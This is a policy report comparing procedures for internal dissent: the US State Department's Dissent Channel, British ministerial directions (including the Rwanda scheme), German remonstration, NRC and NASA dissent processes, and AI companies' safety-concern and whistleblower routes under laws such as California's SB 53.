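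In *Fidelity, Dissent and Hypocrisy*, Rohit Nepal, who represents State Department staff on AFSA's board, strongly objected to an instruction that officers in doubt should favour "fidelity to one's chain of command". He wrote that he had disagreed with policies under presidents of both parties and still received strong evaluations. He also wrote that some colleagues had lost their jobs for working on diversity programmes that the previous administration had told them to carry out, which, if true, means that obedience does not fully protect a career either.

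The fidelity criterion weakens the ban on penalising dissent in evaluations, because a supervisor can now mark an officer down for slow "alignment" without mentioning a dissent cable. Arthur Purcell won his case in 1978 partly because his superiors had cited specific examples of poor judgement, which an expert could check. A claim that he lacked zeal would have been much harder to disprove.

A poor evaluation also does more harm to a career than it used to. By AFSA's estimate, the number of senior Foreign Service officers fell from about 1,200 in January 2025 to 725 in October 2026, which leaves fewer places for people who must win promotion or leave. In May 2026, ABC News (2026) reported on a new evaluation format that limits the number of top scores. AFSA argued that the format would make decisions less fair and more open to bias.

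Officers who think they have suffered for dissenting also have less chance of a remedy. *State Department appeals board, now with limited authority, gains new members* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the administration restricted an appeals board's power to challenge removals and other adverse actions, asserting that the Secretary has the final say. This is apparently the same Foreign Service Grievance Board that cleared Purcell's file. A dissenter may now have to rely on the Secretary whose policy he or she opposed. AFSA can do less to help because Trump ended its collective bargaining rights in March 2025. Its president, John Dinkelman, says he can no longer enter the building.

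Diplomats had also seen what happened to officials who reported bad news by other routes. Nicholas Enrich, a senior USAID official, said the agency put him on leave minutes after he shared a memo criticising the aid cuts, according to The Daily Beast's *State Department*. The cable leaked only days later. The Independent's *Why US officials are reluctant to tell Trump administration the truth* (2025) mentions intelligence officials who lost their jobs after reports that contradicted the administration on Venezuela and Iran. It also quotes a State Department union's email warning staff that the climate was "unlike anything we've seen". None of these officials is known to have used the Dissent Channel, so their cases are not evidence of how the department treats dissenters, but they would still make a cautious officer hesitate to use it.

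Fear is only part of the explanation. AlterNet's *'Sense of fear'*, which summarises a Politico investigation, quotes a senior official who recalled that colleagues in Trump's first term insisted that the White House hear their objections. "There's none of that this time," the official said, because the administration "isn't interested". George Kenney's colleagues gave a similar reason for not dissenting over Bosnia.

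The dissent cables leaked during Trump's first term probably contributed to the distrust. According to the American Foreign Service Association's *Speaking Out*, people who want to remake the Foreign Service cite them as proof that too many officers are disloyal. Timothy Lawson warned of such "blowback" in 2017 without much evidence. There is more evidence now, although people who already distrusted diplomats may just have found the leaks a convenient argument.

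The department says publicly that it values the channel. Bruce called it important, and the rules of September 2026 still exempt internal dissent from advance review. The administration is entitled to expect officials to carry out lawful decisions. Ronald Neumann, a former ambassador quoted by AlterNet, agreed that the Foreign Service had always required loyalty to decisions. But he warned that an administration that suppresses honest advice "will stumble blindly into avoidable dangers".

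Nobody seems to have published a count of dissent messages since January 2025, so it is impossible to say whether diplomats now send fewer. *Press Freedom Report* (2025) mentions that State Department staff circulated letters in March 2025 opposing cutting off funds for broadcasters such as Voice of America, but it does not say whether any went through the Dissent Channel.

### What AFSA's surveys can show

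AFSA sent a voluntary survey to 6,400 active-duty members between 19 August and 19 September 2026 and received 1,061 responses, almost all from State Department staff. Some respondents said that reports from the field had to match Washington's political views and that unwelcome news went unreported, though AFSA's summary does not include how many described such pressure. This problem is more basic than a shortage of dissent cables, because leaders who do not receive the facts cannot know there is anything to dispute.

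In *America's Diplomats*, The Steady State and Cekuta (2026) report that 71 percent of respondents were concerned that someone was monitoring their activities or communications. AFSA cautions that the figure is evidence of apprehension and does not prove that monitoring takes place.

The sample is weak because only about 17 percent of the members replied, and they chose to answer a union that was in open conflict with the administration. Angry members may have been more likely to respond and frightened ones less likely. AFSA itself warns in a December 2026 press release against assuming that the findings represent the whole Foreign Service. The survey also misses most of the experience of people who have already left.

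If every respondent answered the question about monitoring, about 750 people were worried, or 12 percent of the 6,400 whom AFSA asked. The true share among those 6,400 could be anywhere from 12 percent, if none of the members who did not reply were worried, to 95 percent, if all of them were. Even at 12 percent, hundreds of diplomats might hesitate to put an objection in writing.

The previous year's survey drew over 2,000 responses from just over 6,000 members. The AFSA president called that response "statistically significant and reliable" on the podcast *The U.S. Foreign Service at a ‘Breaking Point,’ with John Dinkelman* (McBrien, Dinkelman and Patja, 2026). But members chose whether to respond, and even a large self-selected sample can be unrepresentative. Responses fell by about half in 2026, and it is unclear whether members were more afraid, tired of surveys or less interested.

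Among survey respondents who answered a question about why they might leave before completing a full career, 58 percent cited "moral conflicts about my work". Yet 64 percent of respondents said they would choose the Foreign Service again. If the same people answered both questions, at least 22 percent gave both answers. Many diplomats evidently feel moral conflict about their work but do not regret their choice of career.

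Other federal employees were also afraid to speak up. *Federal government employees are not ok* (Moynihan, 2026) reports a survey by the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service in which only one in four believed they could report wrongdoing without retribution. The law protects reporting wrongdoing much more strongly than dissenting from a policy, so dissenters have even more reason to worry.

### Open letters at other agencies

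In the summer of 2025, staff at three other agencies publicly criticised their leaders. Employees of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, published the Bethesda Declaration on 9 June. More than 300 signed it, most anonymously, to protest against cancelled grants and political interference in research. Staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a "declaration of dissent" on 30 June. On 25 August, current and former staff of the disaster agency FEMA warned that the government was undoing the reforms made after Hurricane Katrina.

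The three agencies reacted differently. The NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said the signers misunderstood his policies but that respectful dissent was productive, and he met some of them. He had helped write a famous open letter against pandemic lockdowns in 2020, so objecting to the method would have been awkward. Even so, in November the NIH put Jenna Norton, one of the main organisers, on leave.

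The EPA accused its signers of sabotaging the administration's agenda and put about 140 of them on leave within days. It later suspended some without pay and dismissed several others, some of whom appealed that December. FEMA began putting named signers on leave the day after their letter appeared. In early December it called 14 of them back to work, then suspended them again almost immediately.

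An open letter reaches the public without a leak, and its signers do not have to wait for a reply that may never come. But it gives an agency a list of people to punish. At FEMA and the EPA, anonymous signers were much safer than those who gave their names. Signers of the USAID cable had some of the same protection, because newspapers printed its arguments without their names. They were not protected from the department, which receives the names of anyone who signs a dissent cable openly.

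## Other designs: Britain, Germany and US technical agencies

An American diplomat who sends a dissent cable can expect a reply, but no senior official has to sign an order overruling the objection, and the public may not hear of it for decades. In Britain, the head of a government department can make a minister take written responsibility for disputed spending. German officials can make their superiors take responsibility for an order that may be illegal. At two US technical agencies, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and NASA, other specialists or more senior managers must examine the objection.

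### Ministerial directions in Britain

Every British department has an "accounting officer", usually its permanent secretary (the most senior civil servant), who answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, the government's rulebook on spending, sets four standards for a proposal. It must have a legal basis and fit the budget ("regularity"), meet Parliament's expectations about public conduct ("propriety"), give good value compared with the alternatives, and be feasible.

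If a proposal falls short, the accounting officer should first try to change it. If that fails and the minister still wants to proceed, the accounting officer must request a ministerial direction, which is a written order to go ahead. The request must name the standard that the proposal does not meet. Once the minister gives the order, the official must follow it "without further ado". The official must also send the papers to Parliament's auditor, to the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, and to the committee that oversees the department. The government normally publishes both the request and the direction on its website.

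Spending that is illegal remains illegal even if a minister orders it. In 1991 Tim Lankester, the top official for overseas aid, objected that a dam on the Pergau river in Malaysia was a bad use of aid money, but the Foreign Secretary, Douglas Hurd, told him to pay for it anyway. The objection later became public, a campaign group sued, and in 1994 the High Court ruled that the aid was unlawful. Lankester's objection did not stop the dam, but it was useful evidence in court.

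The procedure exists because of the accounting officer's duty to Parliament. *Written evidence*, submitted by Ferry, Murphie and Midgley to a parliamentary committee in 2023, explains that officials ask for a direction when they need to disclaim responsibility for a spending decision. Accounting officers cannot ask for one merely because a minister has rejected their advice. A permanent secretary who thinks a war is a terrible idea but lawful and affordable has no grounds to ask for a direction.

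### How often officials ask for one

Ministers issued 104 known directions between 1990 and April 2024, about three a year across the whole government. Treasury figures in Hansard (2000), the parliamentary record, show 26 between 1990 and July 2000, and never more than five in a year. The *Ministerial Directions* page on the government's website lists none from 2011 to 2014. Ministers issued about 20 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, when they had to spend huge sums before anyone could assess value for money. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that Parliament and the press might look less closely at each direction when there were so many.

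These figures are a poor measure of dissent, because some directions are just a way for officials and ministers who agree to act quickly. In April 2025, for example, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, intervened to stop British Steel from closing its blast furnaces. Markson (2025) reports in *British Steel* that the department's permanent secretary, Gareth Davies, agreed with the decision but still asked for a direction because he could not vouch for its value or feasibility.

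The count also leaves out disagreements that ended before a direction was issued. Prospect's *No minister* points out that nobody knows how many proposals accounting officers have improved or stopped by persuasion, and some former officials say the possibility of a direction makes ministers consider other options. If so, a year with no directions might mean that the system was working well or that officials were too timid to use it. The low number of dissent cables is hard to interpret for the same reason. Some directions are also secret. When an MP asked whether ministers had issued any confidential ones since July 2024, the Treasury replied that it does not publish that information, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers* (2026).

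There is some evidence that officials are timid about asking for ministerial directions. Ferry and colleagues describe the Towns Fund, under which ministers chose some towns for grants over others that had scored higher. Officials decided that the choices met the standards because ministers had "provided a rationale". The Public Accounts Committee found the reasons vague and thought the episode had risked the civil service's reputation for impartiality. Some officials worry that asking for a direction would look like a breakdown in their relationship with the minister, and Prospect thinks that asking may limit a permanent secretary's career.

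The procedure applies even to the most senior minister. In February 2026 the Prime Minister had to issue a direction on the terms of the departing Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service. Little requested it on grounds of propriety and value for money in *Letter from Cat Little CB*. The Cabinet Office published her letter and the Prime Minister's reply in *Cabinet Secretary ministerial direction* (2026).

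In 2017, after the official inquiry into the Iraq war, a parliamentary committee proposed widening the system so that the Cabinet Secretary could ask for a direction when a government acted without proper authorisation from the cabinet. Ferry and colleagues are wary of such extensions. They argue that a direction should rest on clear, objective grounds that civil servants are competent to judge. Otherwise unelected officials would be doing Parliament's job of holding ministers to account for bad policy. This is a good argument against directions on whether a war is wise, but a weaker one against the committee's proposal, since whether the cabinet approved a decision is mostly a question of fact.

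### The Rwanda asylum scheme

In April 2022 the British government agreed to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda, which would process their claims and let successful applicants stay. The aim was to deter people from crossing the English Channel in small boats. Matthew Rycroft, permanent secretary at the Home Office, accepted that the plan was regular, proper and feasible, but objected on value for money. Rycroft (2022), in *Letter from Matthew Rycroft to Rt Hon Priti Patel (accessible)*, told the Home Secretary that the scheme would be worth its high cost only if it deterred people, and that the evidence for this was "highly uncertain".

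Rycroft wrote that it was "entirely appropriate" for Patel to decide to proceed, given the scale of the problem, and promised that the department would carry out her decision as well as it could. He did not say the scheme would fail. The letter is much milder than most of the dissent cables that have become public, partly because an accounting officer only has to explain which standard a proposal does not meet.

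Patel (2022), in *Response from Rt Hon Priti Patel to Matthew Rycroft (accessible)*, gave the order the same day. She argued that doing nothing was also expensive, since the asylum system cost more than £1.5 billion a year and hotels for migrants £4.7 million a day. She wrote that it would be "imprudent" to delay the policy for lack of modelling that nobody could produce in advance. Her argument had some merit, because a new deterrent has no track record, but the same reasoning would justify almost any expensive experiment.

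The government published both letters three days later. One showed that the official in charge of the money did not think there was enough evidence for the scheme, and the other gave the minister's reasons for going ahead. Similar disclosures about diplomats' dissent have usually required a leak, a subpoena or a wait of several decades. Publication did not slow the spending, and the Home Office paid Rwanda £140 million that month.

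In a December 2023 letter to two committees, Rycroft (2023) wrote that the original direction also covered a further £100 million paid that April and another £50 million due the following year. Under Treasury rules, accounting officers should check whether a direction is still adequate when circumstances change. There had been a major change in November 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled the policy unlawful because Rwanda was not safe for the people Britain wanted to send there. Rycroft had found no legal obstacle in 2022, so his public objection did not include the problem that did most to hold up the scheme.

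The National Audit Office, Parliament's auditor, investigated after two committee chairs complained that Parliament had too little information about the costs. It reported what the government had spent but did not judge whether the scheme was good value, because that depended on the deterrent effect. Rycroft had faced the same question when he wrote his letter two years earlier, and the auditors could not answer it either.

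A new Labour government scrapped the scheme in July 2024. According to the Home Office (2024), only four people had gone to Rwanda, all volunteers, and the scheme had cost £715 million by June 2024, including £290 million paid to Rwanda. The total also covers work on a related immigration law. The BBC's *Tories spent £700m on Rwanda scheme, Cooper says* reports that James Cleverly, a former Conservative Home Secretary, had accused his successor of using "made up numbers" when she gave a similar figure. Supporters can fairly say that nobody tested the deterrent, because the courts prevented the flights, but Rycroft had warned about uncertainty, and taxpayers bore the cost of it.

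Rycroft does not seem to have suffered for the objection. He was still running the department at the end of 2023 and had been knighted by then. One case cannot show that asking for a direction is safe, but his job required him to ask, and when Patel overruled him by letter, she thanked him for their joint work.

### The Foreign Office's reply over Gaza

Only accounting officers can ask for a direction. On 16 May 2025 more than 300 Foreign Office staff wrote to the Foreign Secretary, David Lammy, about Britain's possible complicity in Israel's conduct in Gaza. They objected to continued arms sales and to a visit by Israel's foreign minister, according to the BBC's *Foreign Office staff told to consider resigning if they disagree over Gaza*. It was at least the fourth such letter since late 2023. The staff made five recommendations, including a "challenge mechanism" to encourage people to speak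 up.

The department's two most senior civil servants, Sir Oliver Robbins and Nick Dyer, replied 13 days later. They said they welcomed "healthy challenge" and had already set up a special Challenge Board and regular listening sessions on the subject. *Civil servants ‘can resign’ if they strongly oppose Gaza policy* (Dunton, 2025) reports that the two told staff who were uncomfortable with a policy that they could learn about the checks built into policymaking, move to other work if personal or family circumstances made the job difficult, or use the protections of the Civil Service Code. For anyone whose disagreement was "profound", the "ultimate recourse" was to resign, which they called "an honourable course".

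One signer said colleagues reacted with "outrage" and felt that the space for challenge was shrinking. Robbins and Dyer were much politer than Sean Spicer had been about the travel-ban cable, and they were describing a long-standing principle of the British civil service, that officials carry out the policies of whichever government is in power, within the law, and leave if they cannot. But the staff had asked for a better way to object from within. By pointing them to resignation, Robbins and Dyer gave the impression that staff had few other options.

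The staff also objected on legal grounds. Some feared that officials who carried out the policy could be liable in later court cases. The government said it had "rigorously applied international law" and had suspended about 30 of 350 arms export licences in September 2024. Mark Smith, who resigned from the Foreign Office in 2024 over arms sales, told the BBC that he had used every available procedure and been "completely ignored".

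A ministerial direction would not have helped them, because arms exports and diplomatic visits cost the government little and so seldom raise questions about spending. A British minister may therefore have to answer publicly for an objection to a policy's cost while keeping private a more serious objection to the policy itself.

### Remonstration in Germany

German law deals directly with the worry about personal liability. Under section 63 of the Federal Civil Service Act, career officials (*Beamte*) bear full personal responsibility for the legality of their official actions. An official who doubts that an order is lawful must therefore tell their immediate superior at once. If the superior upholds the order and the official still has doubts, they must raise them with the next superior up. This is called remonstration. State and local officials follow a nearly identical rule.

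If the higher superior confirms the order, the official must carry it out but is no longer personally responsible for its legality. The official can ask for the confirmation in writing. If an emergency leaves no time to reach the higher superior, the official may have to act immediately and receives the same protection.

Even after superiors confirm an order, an official must refuse to carry it out if doing so would violate human dignity, or would be a crime or regulatory offence that the official can recognise as one. A police officer whose superiors confirm an order to beat a prisoner cannot rely on that confirmation in court. But if an order rests on a disputed reading of building law, for example, a junior official can leave the dispute to the people who gave the order.

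A 2025 border dispute shows how the rule would work in a harder case. In May, Germany's new interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, ordered the federal police to turn back asylum seekers at the country's borders. Many lawyers thought this broke European law, which requires a state to determine which country is responsible for an asylum claim before turning anyone back. A federal police officer who shared their doubts could have raised them with a superior, taken them one level higher, and asked for the order in writing. On 2 June a Berlin court ruled that the police had acted unlawfully in sending three Somalis back to Poland. Dobrindt treated the ruling as applying only to those three people and continued the policy.

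An officer with a written confirmation would have been in a fairly strong position after the ruling, because the court found the action unlawful but did not find that anyone had committed a crime. An officer who had doubted the order and kept quiet would have been at greater risk. The asylum seekers would have been no better off in either case. Remonstration protects the official's conscience and legal position, but it helps the public only if a superior reconsiders when asked to confirm the order.

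It may do so fairly often, because many people are less willing to sign a doubtful order than to give it orally. This is hard to test because there seems to be no national count of remonstrations or their outcomes. Most are probably handled entirely within the office where they began.

Because remonstration is a duty, German officials whose superiors call them disloyal can fairly answer that the law required them to speak. Using the Dissent Channel is optional, so colleagues may wonder why an American diplomat chose to do it. But remonstration covers only legality. German officials can advise against a policy they consider unwise, but they cannot make a superior confirm it in writing on that ground.

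### Differing professional opinions at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The NRC licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants. Its engineers often disagree about whether something is safe, and they have two formal ways to object. Before a document is final, staff can refuse to approve it and attach their reasons, a process called non-concurrence. Staff who disagree with an established position can file a differing professional opinion.

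A senior manager then appoints a panel, usually of three people who were not involved in the original decision. The objector can suggest names for one of the seats. The panel interviews the objector, studies the evidence and writes a report with recommendations. The manager in charge of the office uses the report to make a decision, and a dissatisfied objector can appeal to the executive director for operations, the head of the agency's staff. Once the case is over, the objector can ask the agency to make the file public, with any sensitive information removed.

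Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant on the California coast, used both methods. Newer research by the plant's owner suggested that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than part of its licence allowed for. Peck first refused to concur with the agency's handling of the matter. In July 2013 he filed a differing professional opinion, arguing that the plant should not run until the owner had shown its equipment could withstand the stronger shaking.

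The panel disagreed with Peck. It accepted the agency's view that the plant had already been analysed for a larger earthquake on another fault, the Hosgri, and that there was no immediate danger. Peck thought the licence did not allow the agency to substitute one analysis for the other. He lost the first decision in May 2014 and his appeal in September. By then the Associated Press had obtained and reported his objection, and the NRC released the file after the appeal.

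People with relevant training examined Peck's argument, explained in detail why they rejected it and gave him a chance to answer, which was much more than a restatement of policy. Outside experts can read both sides and decide who was right. But the reactors kept running throughout the process, which took about 14 months, far too long if Peck had been right about an imminent danger. Everyone who judged his case worked for the agency whose position he was attacking.

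The NRC has since come under more pressure to decide quickly. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson. A dispute as long as Peck's would use up most of the time now allowed for a licence. Managers could shorten the reviews, let the licence go ahead while a panel is still working, or discourage objections. Shortening the reviews would be the least harmful, as long as the panels still had time to check the calculations.

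### NASA after Columbia

On 16 January 2003 a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers who studied the film asked through several routes for military satellites or telescopes to photograph the damage, but managers refused or cancelled the requests. Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it up the chain of command. The shuttle broke apart on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

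The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's organisation had "stifled professional differences of opinion". Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. They in effect asked the engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, but the engineers needed the pictures to find out whether it was. A NASA study requested by the board found that rescuing the crew with another shuttle, Atlantis, would have been difficult but might have worked if managers had learned of the damage early in the flight.

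NASA then gave engineers and safety officials a line of authority separate from the managers responsible for budgets and schedules. It also set up an independent engineering centre that could investigate technical problems. Under NASA's dissent procedure, staff who disagree with a decision can come to agree with it, support it despite disagreeing, or file a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and take the document to the next level of management. The dissenter can continue up to the Administrator, who runs the agency.

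NASA's requirement that the two sides write down the agreed facts together is a good one, because a manager would at least know whether they disagreed about the evidence or about how much risk to accept. Arthur Purcell's ambassador could send Washington a rival account of Australia's unions without the two men having to work out what they disagreed about.

A dispute in June 2006 was of the second sort. At a review before the shuttle Discovery's launch, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against flying until the agency had redesigned some of the foam on the fuel tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They recorded their objections but did not take the matter further, because the astronauts could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and landed safely.

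The safe landing does not prove that Griffin was right, since even a reckless launch will usually succeed. The decision was still much better than those made during Columbia's last flight. Griffin heard the objections from the people best qualified to make them, understood them, and took responsibility for the risk. However, Scolese and O'Connor were among NASA's most senior officials, and an engineer in Rocha's position would have needed more courage to get as far.

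In July 2025, nearly 300 current and former NASA employees, many of them anonymous, backed an open letter called the Voyager Declaration. Thousands of people were leaving the agency, and the White House had proposed deep cuts to its budget. The signers objected to changing the engineers' separate line of authority for any reason other than safety. They warned that a "culture of organizational silence" had already begun to undo the lessons of Columbia. A NASA spokesperson replied that the agency would never compromise on safety.

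The signers were a small, self-selected group, and much of their letter was about spending cuts and cancelled missions, so it doesn't show what most engineers thought. But if even a few hundred people at NASA preferred a risky open letter to a procedure built for their concerns, they had lost some trust in that procedure. It may also have been unsuited to this dispute, because a formal dissent can go no higher than the Administrator, and the White House had proposed the cuts.

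### What each design would add to the Dissent Channel

| Question | Ministerial direction | Remonstration | Differing professional opinion | NASA formal dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it? | The department's accounting officer | Career officials who doubt an order's legality | NRC staff | Staff on NASA's programmes and projects |
| Who must answer? | The minister, in writing | The immediate superior, then the next one up | A senior manager, after a panel reports; appeal to the head of staff | The next level of management, then higher if necessary |
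| What record does it leave? | The request and the order | A written confirmation, if the official asks | The objection, panel report and decision | A joint statement of the facts and both positions |
| Who outside can see it? | Parliament and its auditor; normally the public | Nobody as a matter of course | The public, if the objector asks and the agency clears it | Nobody as a matter of course |
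| Can it stop the action? | Only until the minister gives the order | Only until a superior confirms the order, unless it is plainly criminal or violates human dignity | No | Not by itself |
| What protects the user? | The duty to ask; responsibility passes to the minister | The duty to object; responsibility passes upwards | The agency's ban on retaliation | NASA's own policy |

A public record like the British one would have made the biggest difference to the Kabul cable. If the ambassador had been able to ask for a direction in July 2021, Antony Blinken would have had to sign an order to keep the embassy fully staffed, and Congress would have received it within days. He might still have signed, since he believed the intelligence assessments, but he would have had a strong reason to reread the warning first. However, an enemy can also read a published letter, so the State Department would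 need the confidential version of the procedure much more often than the Home Office does.

Shifting responsibility to superiors, as Germany does, would matter most to officials who carry out policies themselves, such as the consular officers who had to apply the first travel ban. They could have asked their superiors to confirm in writing that refusing a particular visa was lawful. The German rule would not help a desk officer who thinks a lawful policy is a disaster, which is the usual reason for writing a dissent cable.

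Expert review would help most with disputes about facts. A panel could have examined whether the government in Kabul was likely to fall sooner than Washington expected, or whether Purcell's labour reports were accurate. The State Department would have to separate the factual part of a dissent from the political part, as NASA tries to do, and send only the factual part to people outside the office that made the policy. The Secretary could still reject the diplomats' advice, but would find it harder to do so by assuming their facts were wrong.

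## How AI companies' routes for safety concerns compare

A researcher at an AI company who thinks a new model is unsafe is in a similar position to an engineer at NASA or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), because the dispute is partly technical and the people in charge may be in a hurry. Three of the leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have escalation routes, procedures for taking a safety concern past an employee's own manager. They published most of their information about these routes after a public protest by staff in 2024.

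### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The four signers who still worked at OpenAI all withheld their names. The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

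The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* describes the employees' main demands. They wanted companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to set up a verifiably anonymous way to reach both the board and regulators. They also wanted protection for people who went public after trying every internal procedure.

The first demand arose from OpenAI's recent practice of asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice in May 2024 after journalists revealed it. In July, anonymous whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, to investigate whether the company's agreements had illegally restricted staff from speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers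 ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

OpenAI answered the letter by agreeing that "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointing to its anonymous hotline and its board's safety committee, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports. It also said staff could question the board at regular sessions and visit leaders during office hours. Both were useful for ordinary questions, but few people would use them to accuse leaders of recklessness in person.

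### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI has since published the most detailed policy of the three. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company, whereas the Dissent Channel excludes contractors.

OpenAI handles "AI Safety Concerns" separately from misconduct. A safety concern is any good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. The company expects staff to start with ordinary discussion, because these concerns often take a lot of background knowledge to resolve. Anyone who is uncomfortable doing that, or thinks the issue needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, the hotline OpenAI introduced in April 2024. Compliance runs the line and can exchange messages with people who report anonymously.

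Compliance then consults specialists. If they conclude that the right people are making or have already made the decision with enough information, the matter can end there. Otherwise Compliance may pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group (which advises those leaders on dangerous capabilities), or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The employee cannot insist that the board see it. OpenAI does not consider the process a formal investigation and promises only to tell the employee when the review is over.

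OpenAI does more for people who report misconduct than for people who raise safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days, assigns an investigator who interviews those involved, and normally gives an update within 30 days. It sets no deadlines for responding to safety concerns.

The two categories also overlap. OpenAI treats an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but it lists failure to follow its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, as a safety concern. An employee who finds that a team skipped a required test may not know whether the team did it on purpose, and therefore which procedure applies.

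OpenAI lets staff go to regulators, the police or Congress without telling the company first. It forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone who has spoken up, but does not count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation. Without some such exception, nobody could criticise the work of a person who had filed a report. But it also gives a resentful manager the same opportunity that Arthur Purcell's ambassador had in 1977, when the embassy punished Purcell through his evaluation.

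AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, warns that a company's internal policy usually gives employees no rights they can enforce in court. American technology companies generally reserve the power to dismiss staff at will. AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This doesn't necessarily mean that reporting internally is riskier, because most whistleblowers probably report internally first. If 95 percent did so and they accounted for 90 percent of the cases, reporting internally would be the safer choice.

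### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels for employees: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its models, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework.

Anthropic was slower than OpenAI to publish its rules. By November 2025 it had described a whistleblower policy in a survey response but had not made one public, according to *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's comparison of AI companies. Anthropic later published its policy for reporting breaches of its framework and posted an updated version on 24 March 2026.

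Anthropic employees file these reports through an outside firm's website, which they can reach from a personal device. By default the reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the framework. This creates a conflict of interest if the officer approved the decision being reported. Anthropic recognised the problem in its 2024 framework and promised a way to take complaints about the officer's own conduct to board members.

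AIWI points out that the published policy is not a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic deals with other lawbreaking and misconduct under separate rules, which it had not published when AIWI wrote. AIWI also thinks that research partners and outside evaluators can use the channel. If they can, that is an advantage, because an outsider testing a model may notice a breach that employees have missed or grown used to.

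Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose directors for its board. The trustees would be well placed to hear an objection to something management wanted to do for commercial reasons, but the Trust is not among the three channels the company lists for staff.

Google DeepMind has published the least about how its staff can escalate a safety concern. Google's public code of conduct bans retaliation and tells employees how to report violations, but it is a general code and does not explain who would review an objection to releasing a model. While Anthropic's policy was still private, AIWI named OpenAI as the only AI company that had published its whistleblowing policy. Drew suggested in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI's latest update could push other companies to follow, but there is no sign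 that Google DeepMind has done so.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for making certain disclosures, or use a contract to stop them from making them, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

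The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

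Developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also give covered employees an anonymous internal route for such reports. The company must send the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, but need not show them to an officer or director whom the employee has accused.

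An American diplomat has no comparable right to regular updates, and an OpenAI employee has one only if the report falls under SB 53. SB 53 also makes it easier for employees to win in court. They must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

The act's main weakness is that it leaves out many people who might see a danger. It may not cover a researcher who trains models but has no responsibility for managing their risks, and it does not cover contractors, because they are not employees. It also does not protect disclosures to journalists or private evaluators. Other California law protects employees more generally when they report lawbreaking, but that does not help someone whose employer has broken no law.

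European Union law requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge reports within seven days, and give feedback on them within three months. Since August 2026, its whistleblower protections have also covered people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. OpenAI's policy says European staff who go to the press may be protected if they have already reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe the public faces imminent or obvious danger. This protection comes closest to what the "Right to Warn" signers wanted, but it is unlikely to help most people at the companies' headquarters in San Francisco.

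Many of Google DeepMind's staff work in London, where British law protects employees who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger and that telling their employer is in the public interest. They do not have to show that anyone broke the law.

The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI workers. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover current employees, former employees and contractors. It would protect people who report that a company failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company broke no law. As of early December 2026, Congress does not seem to have passed it.

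### When the company has broken no rule

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so failing to run a test the framework requires could break the law. Such a breach is also relatively easy to report, because the person reporting it does not need to prove that the model is dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and signed the "Right to Warn" letter, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tried out an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Someone reporting that would only need to show that the board had not approved it.

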